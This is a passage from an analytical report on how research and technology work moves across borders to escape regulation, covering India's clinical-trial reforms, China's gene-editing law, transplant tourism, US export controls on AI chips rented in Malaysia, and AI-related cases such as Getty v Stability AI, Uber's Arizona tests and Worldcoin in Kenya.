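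Some evidence suggests that registration makes results more reliable when it is enforced. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Declaring an outcome makes it harder to search the data for a positive result. But ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved, which would make it harder for any new drug to show a benefit, and the change began before journals required registration.

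None of these studies measured whether participants were safer. Registration could protect participants indirectly, because a regulator or campaign group can look up a trial while it is still recruiting and object to its design. It could also expose trials that a company leaves out of an application. But an unethical trial can still meet the registration requirement. Registering the Surfaxin study would have made its placebo group public but would not have prohibited it.

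### Conditions on research funding

A funder can set conditions before any participant enrols, which a drug regulator often cannot do with foreign trials. The European Commission and a European-African partnership that funds clinical trials adopted the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings in August 2018. The Commission made it a mandatory reference document for projects under Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. The code has 23 short articles grouped under fairness, respect, care and honesty.

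Under one article of the code, research that a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict should not take place in a poorer one, except where local conditions justify it, for instance because the disease is rare in rich countries. The code also calls for a host country's ethics committee to approve a project even if a committee elsewhere already has. The exception for local conditions is reasonable but open to dispute, and defenders of the placebo trial in Bangkok could have relied on it.

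Much of the code concerns consulting communities and dividing benefits fairly, which researchers neglected in many of the published cases. Its effects on these practices are hard to measure because nobody keeps a register of communities that researchers failed to consult.

The published evidence covers how widely funders apply the code. Schroeder and colleagues, who helped write it, reported "stunning success" two years after its launch because it applied in more than 40 countries. They based the count on funding data about where projects subject to the code were taking place, so it does not measure whether researchers changed their plans or treated participants better. A stronger study could compare ethics reviewers' objections to similar projects before and after 2018, or ask host communities about funded and unfunded projects. Growing awareness of ethics dumping could still explain part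 of any improvement, because the Commission had been drawing attention to the problem since 2013.

In May 2025, a US executive order told agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries whose oversight the US government considers inadequate. Such research could make a disease-causing organism more harmful or more transmissible. The main danger is to the public, including people in the United States, because an outbreak that began in a foreign laboratory could spread anywhere.

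The order can affect work that the American government does not pay for, because it instructs agencies to make grant recipients certify that they do not take part in or fund such research abroad in breach of the policy. An institution that violates the terms could lose its existing grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A university with hundreds of unrelated federal grants would therefore risk losing far more than the cost of one foreign project, but the penalty would not affect a foreign laboratory with no American money or partners.

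No public evaluation has shown whether the order reduced risky work or only changed who pays for it. A count of cancelled grants would not show which happened, because a laboratory could continue with money from its own government, and might then share less information with American scientists. Accidents are too rare for a few years without one to prove that the policy worked. Better evidence would come from tracking whether the affected laboratories stopped the work, found other funders or adopted stricter safeguards.

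## Controls applied by host countries, courts and patients' home countries

Unlike foreign regulators, a host country's officials can enter a hospital without asking another government, and they can stop a trial before anyone has taken the drug. They may be reluctant to use these powers because trials bring income and expertise. India's government tightened its rules under pressure from local campaigners, and figures on trial approvals are available for the years before, during and after the change.

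### India's reforms

Drug trials in India multiplied after 2005, when the country became fully bound by world trade rules on patents (Paramasivan, Davies and colleagues, 2021, *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research*). The New Economy's *Medical research is conducted in developing countries to avoid ethics legislation* adds that India relaxed its research ethics laws that year to attract the industry. According to an answer to parliament, *Clinical Trials* (India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, 2012), the national drug regulator granted more than 1,500 trial permissions between 2009 and October 2012. In roughly the same period, it made only 14 routine inspections and investigated nine cases of alleged irregularities. Contract research organisations (CROs) did not have to register.

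In 2012 Swasthya Adhikar Manch, an Indian health-rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court over trials by multinational drug companies. Documents before the court in 2013 showed that 2,868 participants had died during trials between 2005 and 2012, and that compensation had been paid in only 82 cases, according to *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury*. But the ministry attributed few deaths to the trials (16 of 637 in 2009), and it reported compensation for 21 of the 22 deaths it attributed to trials in 2010. With so few inspections, outsiders could hardly check those attributions.

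The government had published draft rules in 2012 and brought them into force early in 2013. Sponsors now had to pay for injuries and deaths, ethics committees had to register, and the regulator could inspect sites and bar offenders from future trials. The Supreme Court then briefly halted approvals of new trials, and on 21 October 2013 it ordered researchers to make an audiovisual recording of the consent process in every trial. Inspectors can use the recording to check whether a doctor explained the study, which they cannot tell from a signed form.

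The regulator later narrowed the duty to record consent on video. *A Retrospective Study of Ethics Committee Monitoring Checklists* explains that video became compulsory only for vulnerable people in trials of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient), and that audio alone was enough for patients with HIV or leprosy. The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of March 2019 kept recorded consent and regulated non-drug research for the first time.

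The table shows how many applications the regulator received and how many permissions it granted. Its figures come from the 2012 answer, two later ministry answers, both titled *Clinical Trials* (2015 and 2019), and the ministry data in Roy's *Over 9,000 Serious Adverse Events Reported in India Clinical Trials* (2026). These sources have no full-year totals for 2015, 2019 or 2020, and give application numbers only up to 2014.

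| Year | Applications | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 492 | 488 |
| 2010 | 546 | 529 |
| 2011 | 306 | 283 |
| 2012 | 480 | 253 |
| 2013 | 207 | 73 |
| 2014 | 230 | 198 |
| 2016 | – | 129 |
| 2017 | – | 213 |
| 2018 | – | 196 |
| 2021 | – | 268 |
| 2022 | – | 219 |
| 2023 | – | 249 |
| 2024 | – | 213 |
| 2025 | – | 284 |

The 2013 rules cannot explain the whole fall, because more than half of it came in 2011. Companies submitted 44% fewer applications that year, and the regulator still approved nearly all of them. Applications recovered in 2012, but permissions did not. The regulator granted 244 permissions by the end of October but only nine in November and December, when another 90 applications arrived. Approvals had almost stopped before the new rules existed, probably because the scandals and the court case had made officials cautious. It was only in 2013 that applications and approvals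 both fell. Permissions regained most of what they had lost in 2014, but the 2025 figure is still little more than half the 2010 peak.

Exploitation may have fallen, because fewer trials meant fewer people in bad ones, and the new rules gave participants a claim to compensation and a record of what a doctor had told them. It is unclear from the ministry's figures on harm whether it did. Reports of serious injuries dropped from 2,786 in 2012 to 1,122 in 2013, but deaths that officials linked to trials rose from 16 to at least 44, perhaps only because officials had begun to examine deaths more carefully. Compensation payments fell from 63.6 million rupees in 2021 to 19.3 million in 2025, although reports of serious adverse events rose from 1,811 to 2,173. Payments may have fallen because trials caused less of the harm or because families found it harder to get paid.

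Direct evidence on consent is scarce. Paramasivan and colleagues found 80 studies of research ethics in India, most of which tested what students, patients or committee members knew. Of the 53 studies that gave fieldwork dates, only 17 did any fieldwork in or after 2013. Trial design did improve. *Phase III Trials in India* compares 1,385 late-stage trials registered in two periods and finds that the share assigning patients to treatments at random rose from 88.7% to 94.8%. Better design exposes fewer people to risk for a useless result, but a well-designed trial can still enrol people who do not understand it.

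The other interpretation is that India lost useful research too. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta (2016), in *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India*, blame the court's conditions for the drop and call for a "much-needed resumption" of research. The US National Institutes of Health suspended 40 trials in India in July 2013, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. As a public funder with no drug to sell, it was unlikely to be exploiting patients, so at least some of the interrupted work was probably worth doing. Pharmaceutical Technology also reports that industry trials fell much faster than others from 2010 to 2013, and that trials without an industry sponsor kept increasing until 2012. The International Bar Association's *India's clinical trials landscape* claims that several life-saving drugs reached India years late as a result, though companies also delay launches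 over prices and patents.

*Across Time*, a history of Indian trials, attributes the decline mainly to confusion. Sponsors waited because nobody had explained how the compensation rules would work, how many trials one doctor could run, or which hospitals qualified. The 2014 rebound fits this account, since compensation and committee registration were still compulsory when approvals rose again. If confusion was the main cause, much of the 2013 loss came from how the government introduced the protections, and India could have had most of them without that loss.

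The damage to research in 2013 is better documented than the benefit to participants, mainly because regulators count approvals but there is no similar count of participants' misunderstandings. A researcher could narrow this gap by tracing the trials that sponsors withdrew and checking whether they ran elsewhere, and on what terms.

The 2012 petition was still before the Supreme Court in April 2026. The petitioners now cite 8,205 deaths between 2005 and July 2025 and complain that the government has weakened the rules on recorded consent, according to Counterview's *Staggering toll of clinical trials, 8,205 deaths* (2026). Their total again includes reported deaths from any cause. The government argues that the 2019 rules and a 2024 amendment have left the court nothing to decide. According to ThePrint's *SC seeks composite documents on clinical trial rules and shortcomings in those* (2026),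 the judges asked the petitioners to list the remaining gaps.

### China after He Jiankui

When He Jiankui edited the twins' embryos in 2018, Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Those rules carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

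China then closed the gap in its criminal law. An amendment in force since March 2021 makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum prison sentence is three years in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, human health and ethics. Guidelines from 2024 repeat the ban on using edited embryos clinically.

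The offence depends on what a scientist does with the embryo, so a prosecutor no longer has to show that the scientist lacked a medical licence. A foreign doctor therefore can no longer avoid the law by using a licensed Chinese clinic. China's criminal code can also apply to Chinese citizens abroad, so a Chinese scientist could not count on escaping it by working in another country. It applies much less readily to foreigners, and no Chinese court tried the American scientist who allegedly advised He Jiankui.

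It is hard to say whether the law deters anyone. Very few scientists have ever wanted to do this, and any who succeeded in secret would not appear in any record. He Jiankui's prosecution began only after he had announced the births himself.

### The San code of research ethics

Geneticists have studied the San, indigenous peoples of southern Africa with some of the oldest human genetic lineages, for decades. San leaders in South Africa concluded that most academic research on the San was neither requested nor useful, and in 2017 they issued their own code for researchers. Schroeder describes it as the first such code from an indigenous population in Africa. The short code illustrates its demands with past wrongs, such as researchers avoiding San leaders or photographing breastfeeding mothers and children in their homes. San elder Petrus Vaalbooi told the project behind the code about "clever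 people who come and tempt us with 10 rand or five rand".

A study of a group's DNA can embarrass or harm members who never took part. National rules usually miss this problem, because an ethics committee asks whether each participant consents. The code also requires researchers to approach the community's leaders, which gives those members some protection, provided the leaders represent them.

The New Economy states that researchers working in the region must follow the San code. The code is not a statute, and San leaders cannot fine a university that ignores it. Their main power is to refuse access, but a researcher can get round a refusal by using stored samples or approaching individuals. Most of the code's force therefore comes from funders, universities and journals that require researchers to follow it. The University of Cape Town adopted the related global code in April 2019, which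 may help, but neither Schroeder nor The New Economy describes a study that researchers changed or abandoned because of the San code. Records of the proposals that San leaders received, amended and refused would be better evidence of the code's effect than a count of the institutions that endorse it.

### Suing a sponsor in its own country

Participants can also sue for compensation in the sponsor's country. The families of children in Pfizer's trial in Kano sued in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring civil claims in American federal courts for violations of international law. A judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2009 in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer*, by two votes to one.

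The majority held that international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent, and that this norm is specific enough and widely accepted enough to support a lawsuit. It relied on the Nuremberg Code, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, the Declaration of Helsinki and a United Nations treaty on civil and political rights. It also accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that Nigerian officials had taken part by helping Pfizer import the drug and use the hospital. The court did not decide whether the families' account was true.

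No court ever decided whether the families' allegations against Pfizer were true. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Pfizer's appeal in 2010, and the parties settled in 2011 on confidential terms. Pfizer had already agreed in 2009 to pay $75 million to settle with Kano State, including up to $35 million for participants. The first four families to receive money from that fund got $175,000 each in August 2011, 15 years after the trial. The American ruling that let the families sue came six months before the Kano settlement and probably strengthened the Nigerian side. But Nigerian authorities had also been pursuing Pfizer in their own courts since 2007, so the ruling was not the only pressure on the company to settle.

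Later decisions of the Supreme Court closed the route step by step:

- *Kiobel* (2013) barred claims over violations that took place outside the United States.
- *Jesner* (2018) excluded claims against foreign corporations, which would cover a sponsor's overseas subsidiary.
- *Nestlé* (2021) held that general corporate activity in the United States is not enough to make a case domestic.
- *Cisco* (2026) held that courts may not create any new right to sue under the statute.

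After *Kiobel*, the Kano families would have had to argue that Pfizer's American office ran the trial, as the Nigerian panel had found, and *Nestlé* would have made that argument harder. A few medical cases still continued. In January 2019 a federal judge allowed a $1 billion suit to proceed against Johns Hopkins, Bristol-Myers Squibb and the Rockefeller Foundation over 1940s experiments that infected hundreds of Guatemalans with syphilis, but the defendants later won.

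The last of these rulings, the US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* of 23 June 2026, concerned technology. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance systems that let the Chinese government find and persecute them. Six of the nine justices held that only Congress can create a right to sue over violations of international norms, and that such suits almost always risk interfering with foreign policy. The court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets some torture victims and their relatives sue, does not cover those who only assist in torture.

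The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* that only three historically recognised claims survive: those concerning piracy, the rights of ambassadors, and safe conduct (a government's promise of protected passage). Families can therefore no longer bring a claim like the one in *Abdullahi* in federal court unless Congress passes a new law. They could still bring an ordinary injury claim under state or foreign law, but they would face disputes over whether an American court should hear it and which country's law applies.

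### Israel's transplant law

Israel applied controls to its own patients. Organs were scarce there, and patients who bought kidneys abroad could claim the cost from the public health funds. *The rise and decline of Israel's participation in the global organ trade* (Efrat, 2013) attributes this policy to the pleas of desperate patients and to the money it saved. The sellers were often poor people in countries with weak enforcement.

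The Organ Transplant Law of 2008 stopped the payments. Insurers may reimburse a transplant abroad only if it complies with both the host country's law and Israel's (Berzon, 2018, *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law*). The second condition matters most, because an operation that breaks Israel's ban on trading organs is ineligible even if the host country has lax rules or its officials certify the sale as a gift. An Israeli court dismissed a claim against the Phoenix insurance company for refusing to cover a transplant in Kosovo, according to *The Science and Social Necessity of Deceased Organ Donation*.

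The number of Israelis who received kidneys abroad fell from 155 in 2006 and 143 in 2007 to 35 in 2011. *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased and living donor kidney* reports a median of 143 a year for 2006 to 2008 and fewer than 45 for 2009 to 2011. Tablet reports that by 2013 transplants abroad had fallen to a quarter of their peak, and that most of the remaining ones were lawful, under schemes that admit foreign patients.

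Host countries were also restricting transplants for foreigners in the same years. In the Philippines, a major destination, the number of foreign transplant recipients fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011, according to Padilla, Danovitch and Lavee (2013) in *Impact of legal measures prevent transplant tourism*. The Philippines had been receiving more than three times as many foreign patients as Israel sent to all countries, so its restrictions could have stopped many Israelis even if their insurers had kept paying. Israel and the Philippines changed their laws at almost the same time, so the effects cannot be separated using the figures from what Padilla and colleagues call a "natural experiment". A better comparison would be patients from a country that also used Philippine hospitals but did not restrict insurance.

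Israel also made it easier to get a kidney at home. The same law reimbursed living donors for their expenses, and *Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* attributes the decline in travel partly to this. The median annual number of living-donor transplants rose from 56 before the law to 78 after it, with 117 in 2011. Some of that increase had little to do with the law. Matnat Chayim, a charity whose donors are nearly all Orthodox Jews, arranged 463 of the 1,032 living kidney donations between 2009 and 2016.

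The extra donors account for only part of the fall. In 2011 Israel had about 60 more living-donor transplants than in a typical year before the law, but about 110 fewer patients went abroad. Some of the remaining patients may have received organs from deceased donors, and some probably stayed on dialysis or died waiting. The insurance rule is still a likely cause of much of the decline, because few families can pay for an illegal transplant themselves and the drop began soon after the law passed. Its success also depended on giving patients an alternative to going abroad.

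### Stem-cell clinics without an insurer

Clinics in many countries sell stem-cell injections for conditions such as autism, spinal injury and multiple sclerosis without good evidence that they work, and some patients travel abroad for them. These patients usually pay from savings, loans or donations rather than through insurance, so their home countries cannot curb this travel by stopping insurers from paying.

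A patient's home country may not know how many people go abroad for treatment. Doctors at home soon learn about a transplant because the patient needs drugs and check-ups for life, but someone who comes back from a course of injections may never mention it. India's government knew of 59 providers of stem-cell treatment but kept no central count of their patients, according to SCC Online's *Stem cell therapy for Autism*.

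Host countries can also restrict the treatments themselves. On 30 January 2026, India's Supreme Court held that doctors may give stem cells for autism only within approved and monitored trials. The judges rejected the argument that parents had chosen the treatment freely, reasoning that nobody can validly consent without adequate information about whether it works. They also urged the government not to let researchers charge participants for experimental treatment, which would remove clinics' main reason for presenting commercial treatment as a trial.

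Even a host country that is willing to restrict a treatment can take years to do so. India's medical regulator accepted in December 2022 that offering stem cells for autism was professional misconduct, but clinics kept offering them, and the Delhi High Court let some existing treatments continue out of respect for patients' choices. The 2026 ruling will probably make such clinics harder to run openly in India, but it does not stop Indian families from flying to clinics in other countries.

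### How much each control depended on the host

Of these controls, Israel's insurance rule required the least cooperation from foreign governments. Israeli insurers could refuse payment without needing a foreign inspection or an extradition. They did need to know what had happened in the operating theatre, but patients had to supply the paperwork to claim the money. Drug companies seeking approval must likewise document what they did abroad. The rule did not restrain patients who could afford to pay for the operation themselves.

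The American lawsuits needed no permission from Nigeria either, but they depended on Nigerian evidence, including hospital records and an expert report that the government had kept secret. They were also slow and could only compensate families for a clinical trial that had ended years before.

Unlike an insurer or a foreign court, India and China could act before or during the work. Their rules most constrain a sponsor that needs one of those countries in particular, such as a company that must test its drug on Indian patients before selling it in India. A sponsor that only wants untreated patients and low costs can choose another host. The annual number of trials approved in India fell by 456 between 2010 and 2013, and nobody has established how many of the lost trials went to other countries.

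## AI developers that have moved work across borders

Nobody keeps a public register of where AI companies train and test their systems, so the evidence that they move work to other jurisdictions consists of a few cases that journalists, courts and accident investigators have documented. The largest case involves computing power.

### Chinese developers and rented American chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have responded partly by renting such chips in other countries. This differs from moving a drug trial abroad, because the obstacle was a foreign government's control over the supply of chips, not a ban on the work by the developers' own government.

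US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company receives them elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company's data centre.

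Huang and Lin's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, gives the most detailed account of such a rental. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and they planned to build the model there and bring it home. The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, according to an extract from the Journal's report posted on Slashdot.

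The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also split the drives between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

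These precautions show that the company expected trouble, but not that it broke the law. If renting was lawful, the episode is a clear example of avoision, since the export controls were meant to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models on these chips. It might have been evasion if someone had exported the chips to Malaysia knowing they were for a Chinese company. Lawyers disagree about such arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls several statements BIS has since made about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

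Malaysia's government began checking the report within a week, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The American response came 17 months later.

### The American rule of November 2026

A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. The text of the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's summary set out these main terms:

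- **Remote access:** Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The test looks at the headquarters of the ultimate parent company too.
- **Threshold:** "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count together.
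- **Change of customer:** The duty also applies if a data centre starts serving such a company after the chips have arrived.
- **Existing customers:** Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- **Exemption:** The remote access rule does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.
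- **High-risk destinations:** Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent and the exporter reports the shipment.

The threshold is low. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. If each of the 300 rented servers in Malaysia had held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the hard-drive company would have reached about three times the threshold. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) judges in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

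American officials still cannot stop a training run in Malaysia. They can only penalise the data centre by restricting its access to new American chips, which it needs to stay competitive. This works like territorial extension, except that the condition applies to buying an American product rather than selling in the American market, so it can influence even a developer that doesn't want American customers. The method requires the restricting country to control something that is hard to replace, which few countries do.

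The rule also puts pressure on host countries. BIS intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia accepted that its data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The following week the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia then told data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. One of them, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*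 (2026).

India protested against the European decision on GVK Biosciences, but Malaysia cooperated quickly, probably because it had so much to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and American investors contributed more than Chinese ones.

Enforcement will depend on identifying the customer. The company with the hard drives had already placed a Malaysian entity and an offshore parent between itself and the data centre, so the rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate indirect ownership. A developer could also split its work among several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. That might suit many small jobs, but it would slow the training of one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

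### Early effects of the rule

Most reports from the rule's first two weeks rely on unnamed sources and describe plans. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware, including rentals, to Chinese suppliers. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. None of the three had settled on an amount because they were waiting to see how aggressively the United States would enforce the rule. The model of Lancieri and colleagues would predict this delay.

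The rule can hardly explain much of the delay to the next flagship model of Z.AI, one of the smaller Chinese developers, because the delay was already under way when the rule took effect on the 19th. AsiaOne presents the delay as a sign that the rule was already disrupting the industry, but an earlier report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), attributes it partly to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI had planned to release the model in November, and the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

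Lenders seem to have reacted faster than developers. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving Chinese companies, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Bloomberg reported no cancelled deals. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity South-East Asian operators had signed for "may not happen". The price of renting one of Nvidia's newer chips, the B300, fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. Lower Chinese demand could explain the fall, but so could other factors.

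If Chinese developers lose the rented chips, some of their work may return to China. They would struggle to do all of it there, because Chinese chip factories cannot meet demand and the same rule limits Chinese designers' use of foreign manufacturers. Total training might therefore fall, as the American government wants. But the rule does not require anyone to test a model for dangers, and other governments would find it harder to observe work that returns to China.

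The chip restrictions were clearly the main reason for training abroad in the hard-drive case, since the company had no other obvious reason to fly its data to Malaysia and the finished model back. The restrictions explain less of the wider Chinese presence in South-East Asia, where some data centres run social media and online shopping services that a company might want near its users anyway. In either case, the developer remains subject to Chinese courts, which have no reason to enforce American export policy. American law can most easily penalise the companies that supply the chips or rent them out.

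### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Training a model abroad can put a developer outside a country's law, even when nobody has shown that it went abroad for that reason. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in the English High Court. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its images to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. British copyright law restricts copying within the United Kingdom, so the claim depended on where the computers were as well as what they copied.

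Getty accepted by the trial that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It abandoned its claim about training in closing submissions, which also ended a related claim about its database rights. The court therefore never decided whether the training would have been unlawful in Britain. The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* shows that the judge had the court's order record that Getty had "fought all the way to closing submissions" before dropping those claims.

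Getty's remaining copyright claim did not depend on where the training took place. British law also forbids importing or dealing in an article with reason to believe it is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was such an article because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge rejected this argument on 4 November 2025, finding that the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won a limited point on trade marks.

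Getty received permission to appeal on the copyright question on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the original. Tobitt (2025) reports the judge's view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". HLC, a legal database, still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. If Getty wins, British law would treat some models trained abroad much as medicines law treats drugs tested abroad, by setting a condition for their entry into the country. If Getty loses, a developer could avoid British copyright claims over training by renting computers elsewhere, even if its headquarters stayed in London.

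The case offers little evidence about Stability's motive. Cheap and plentiful computing power would explain training outside Britain at least as well as copyright law does. The company also remained within reach of the courts. The High Court had authority over Stability, and the only thing missing was an act of copying in Britain for it to judge. Getty is also suing in California, according to Mondaq, and a court there could still rule on the training.

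### Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona

Uber's move from California to Arizona crossed only a state border, but it is one of the clearest cases of a developer leaving because of a rule. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. The permit cost only $150, but holders had to report crashes and the occasions when a human driver took over. Uber argued that it did not need the permit because an employee sat behind the wheel and supervised the car. After a week California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked its cars to Arizona the next day. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had encouraged such tests since 2015 and publicly contrasted his state's welcome with California's regulation.

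On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control.

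The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. They listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. The investigators traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.
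- Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

Weak oversight in the host state was therefore part of the official explanation, but Uber's own conduct was a larger part. It is unclear whether staying in California would have prevented a similar crash. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing there, and the state did not have to approve the car's software before it went on the road. Mandatory reports might have shown outsiders how often drivers had to intervene, but not whether a driver was looking at a phone.

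Uber plainly moved its tests to Arizona in December 2016 to avoid California's permit. It seems to have objected to the permit's conditions, since the fee was trivial for a company of its size. Arizona suspended the tests eight days after Herzberg's death, and Uber soon settled with members of her family. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Although the company had remained subject to American courts and federal investigators after the move, the only person to receive a criminal penalty was the test driver, an employee who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to probation.

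### Worldcoin's iris scans in Kenya

Collecting biometric data requires people to agree, as a drug trial does, whereas a road test exposes anyone nearby. Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a project of the American company Tools for Humanity. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives them a digital credential showing that they are human. The project began trial scans in Kenya and other countries in 2021 and used some of the images to train its iris-recognition software. When it launched worldwide in July 2023, it offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50, to sign up. Crowds queued in Nairobi, and about 350,000 Kenyans had signed up by the time the government suspended the scans on 2 August.

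Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already required valid consent, and a risk assessment before an organisation processes especially sensitive data. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, brought a case with others, and on 5 May 2025 the High Court held that the project had not adequately assessed the risks and that consent in return for cryptocurrency was not valid. The judge ordered the company to delete the Kenyan biometric data within seven days under the supervision of the data protection commissioner, and barred it from collecting more without a proper assessment and valid consent.

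A $50 payment is more persuasive where wages are low, so a company that wants many volunteers quickly has a financial reason to recruit in poorer countries, even if their laws are strict. This reasoning resembles ethics committees' concern about paying participants too much. Worldcoin is unlikely to have chosen Kenya mainly to escape privacy law, because it also scanned people in Spain and Germany, which have some of the world's strictest privacy rules. Spain's regulator halted the scans there in March 2024. Worldcoin may still have expected weaker enforcement in Kenya. Financial rules probably affected where it offered payments, since Americans could not receive the tokens at the 2023 launch.

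The Kenyan government could stop the scanning because it required operators, devices and customers in Kenya, but undoing the result was harder. The court's order came 21 months after the suspension, and a commissioner in Nairobi needs the company's cooperation to confirm that no copies remain on computers abroad. Deleting the images also would not change any software already trained on them. The same difficulty could arise with health data that developers gather abroad.

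### Data labelling and content moderation in Kenya

AI companies also send work abroad that is legal at home but unpleasant and expensive to do there. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, to label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for its chatbot. Sama's workers in Nairobi took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

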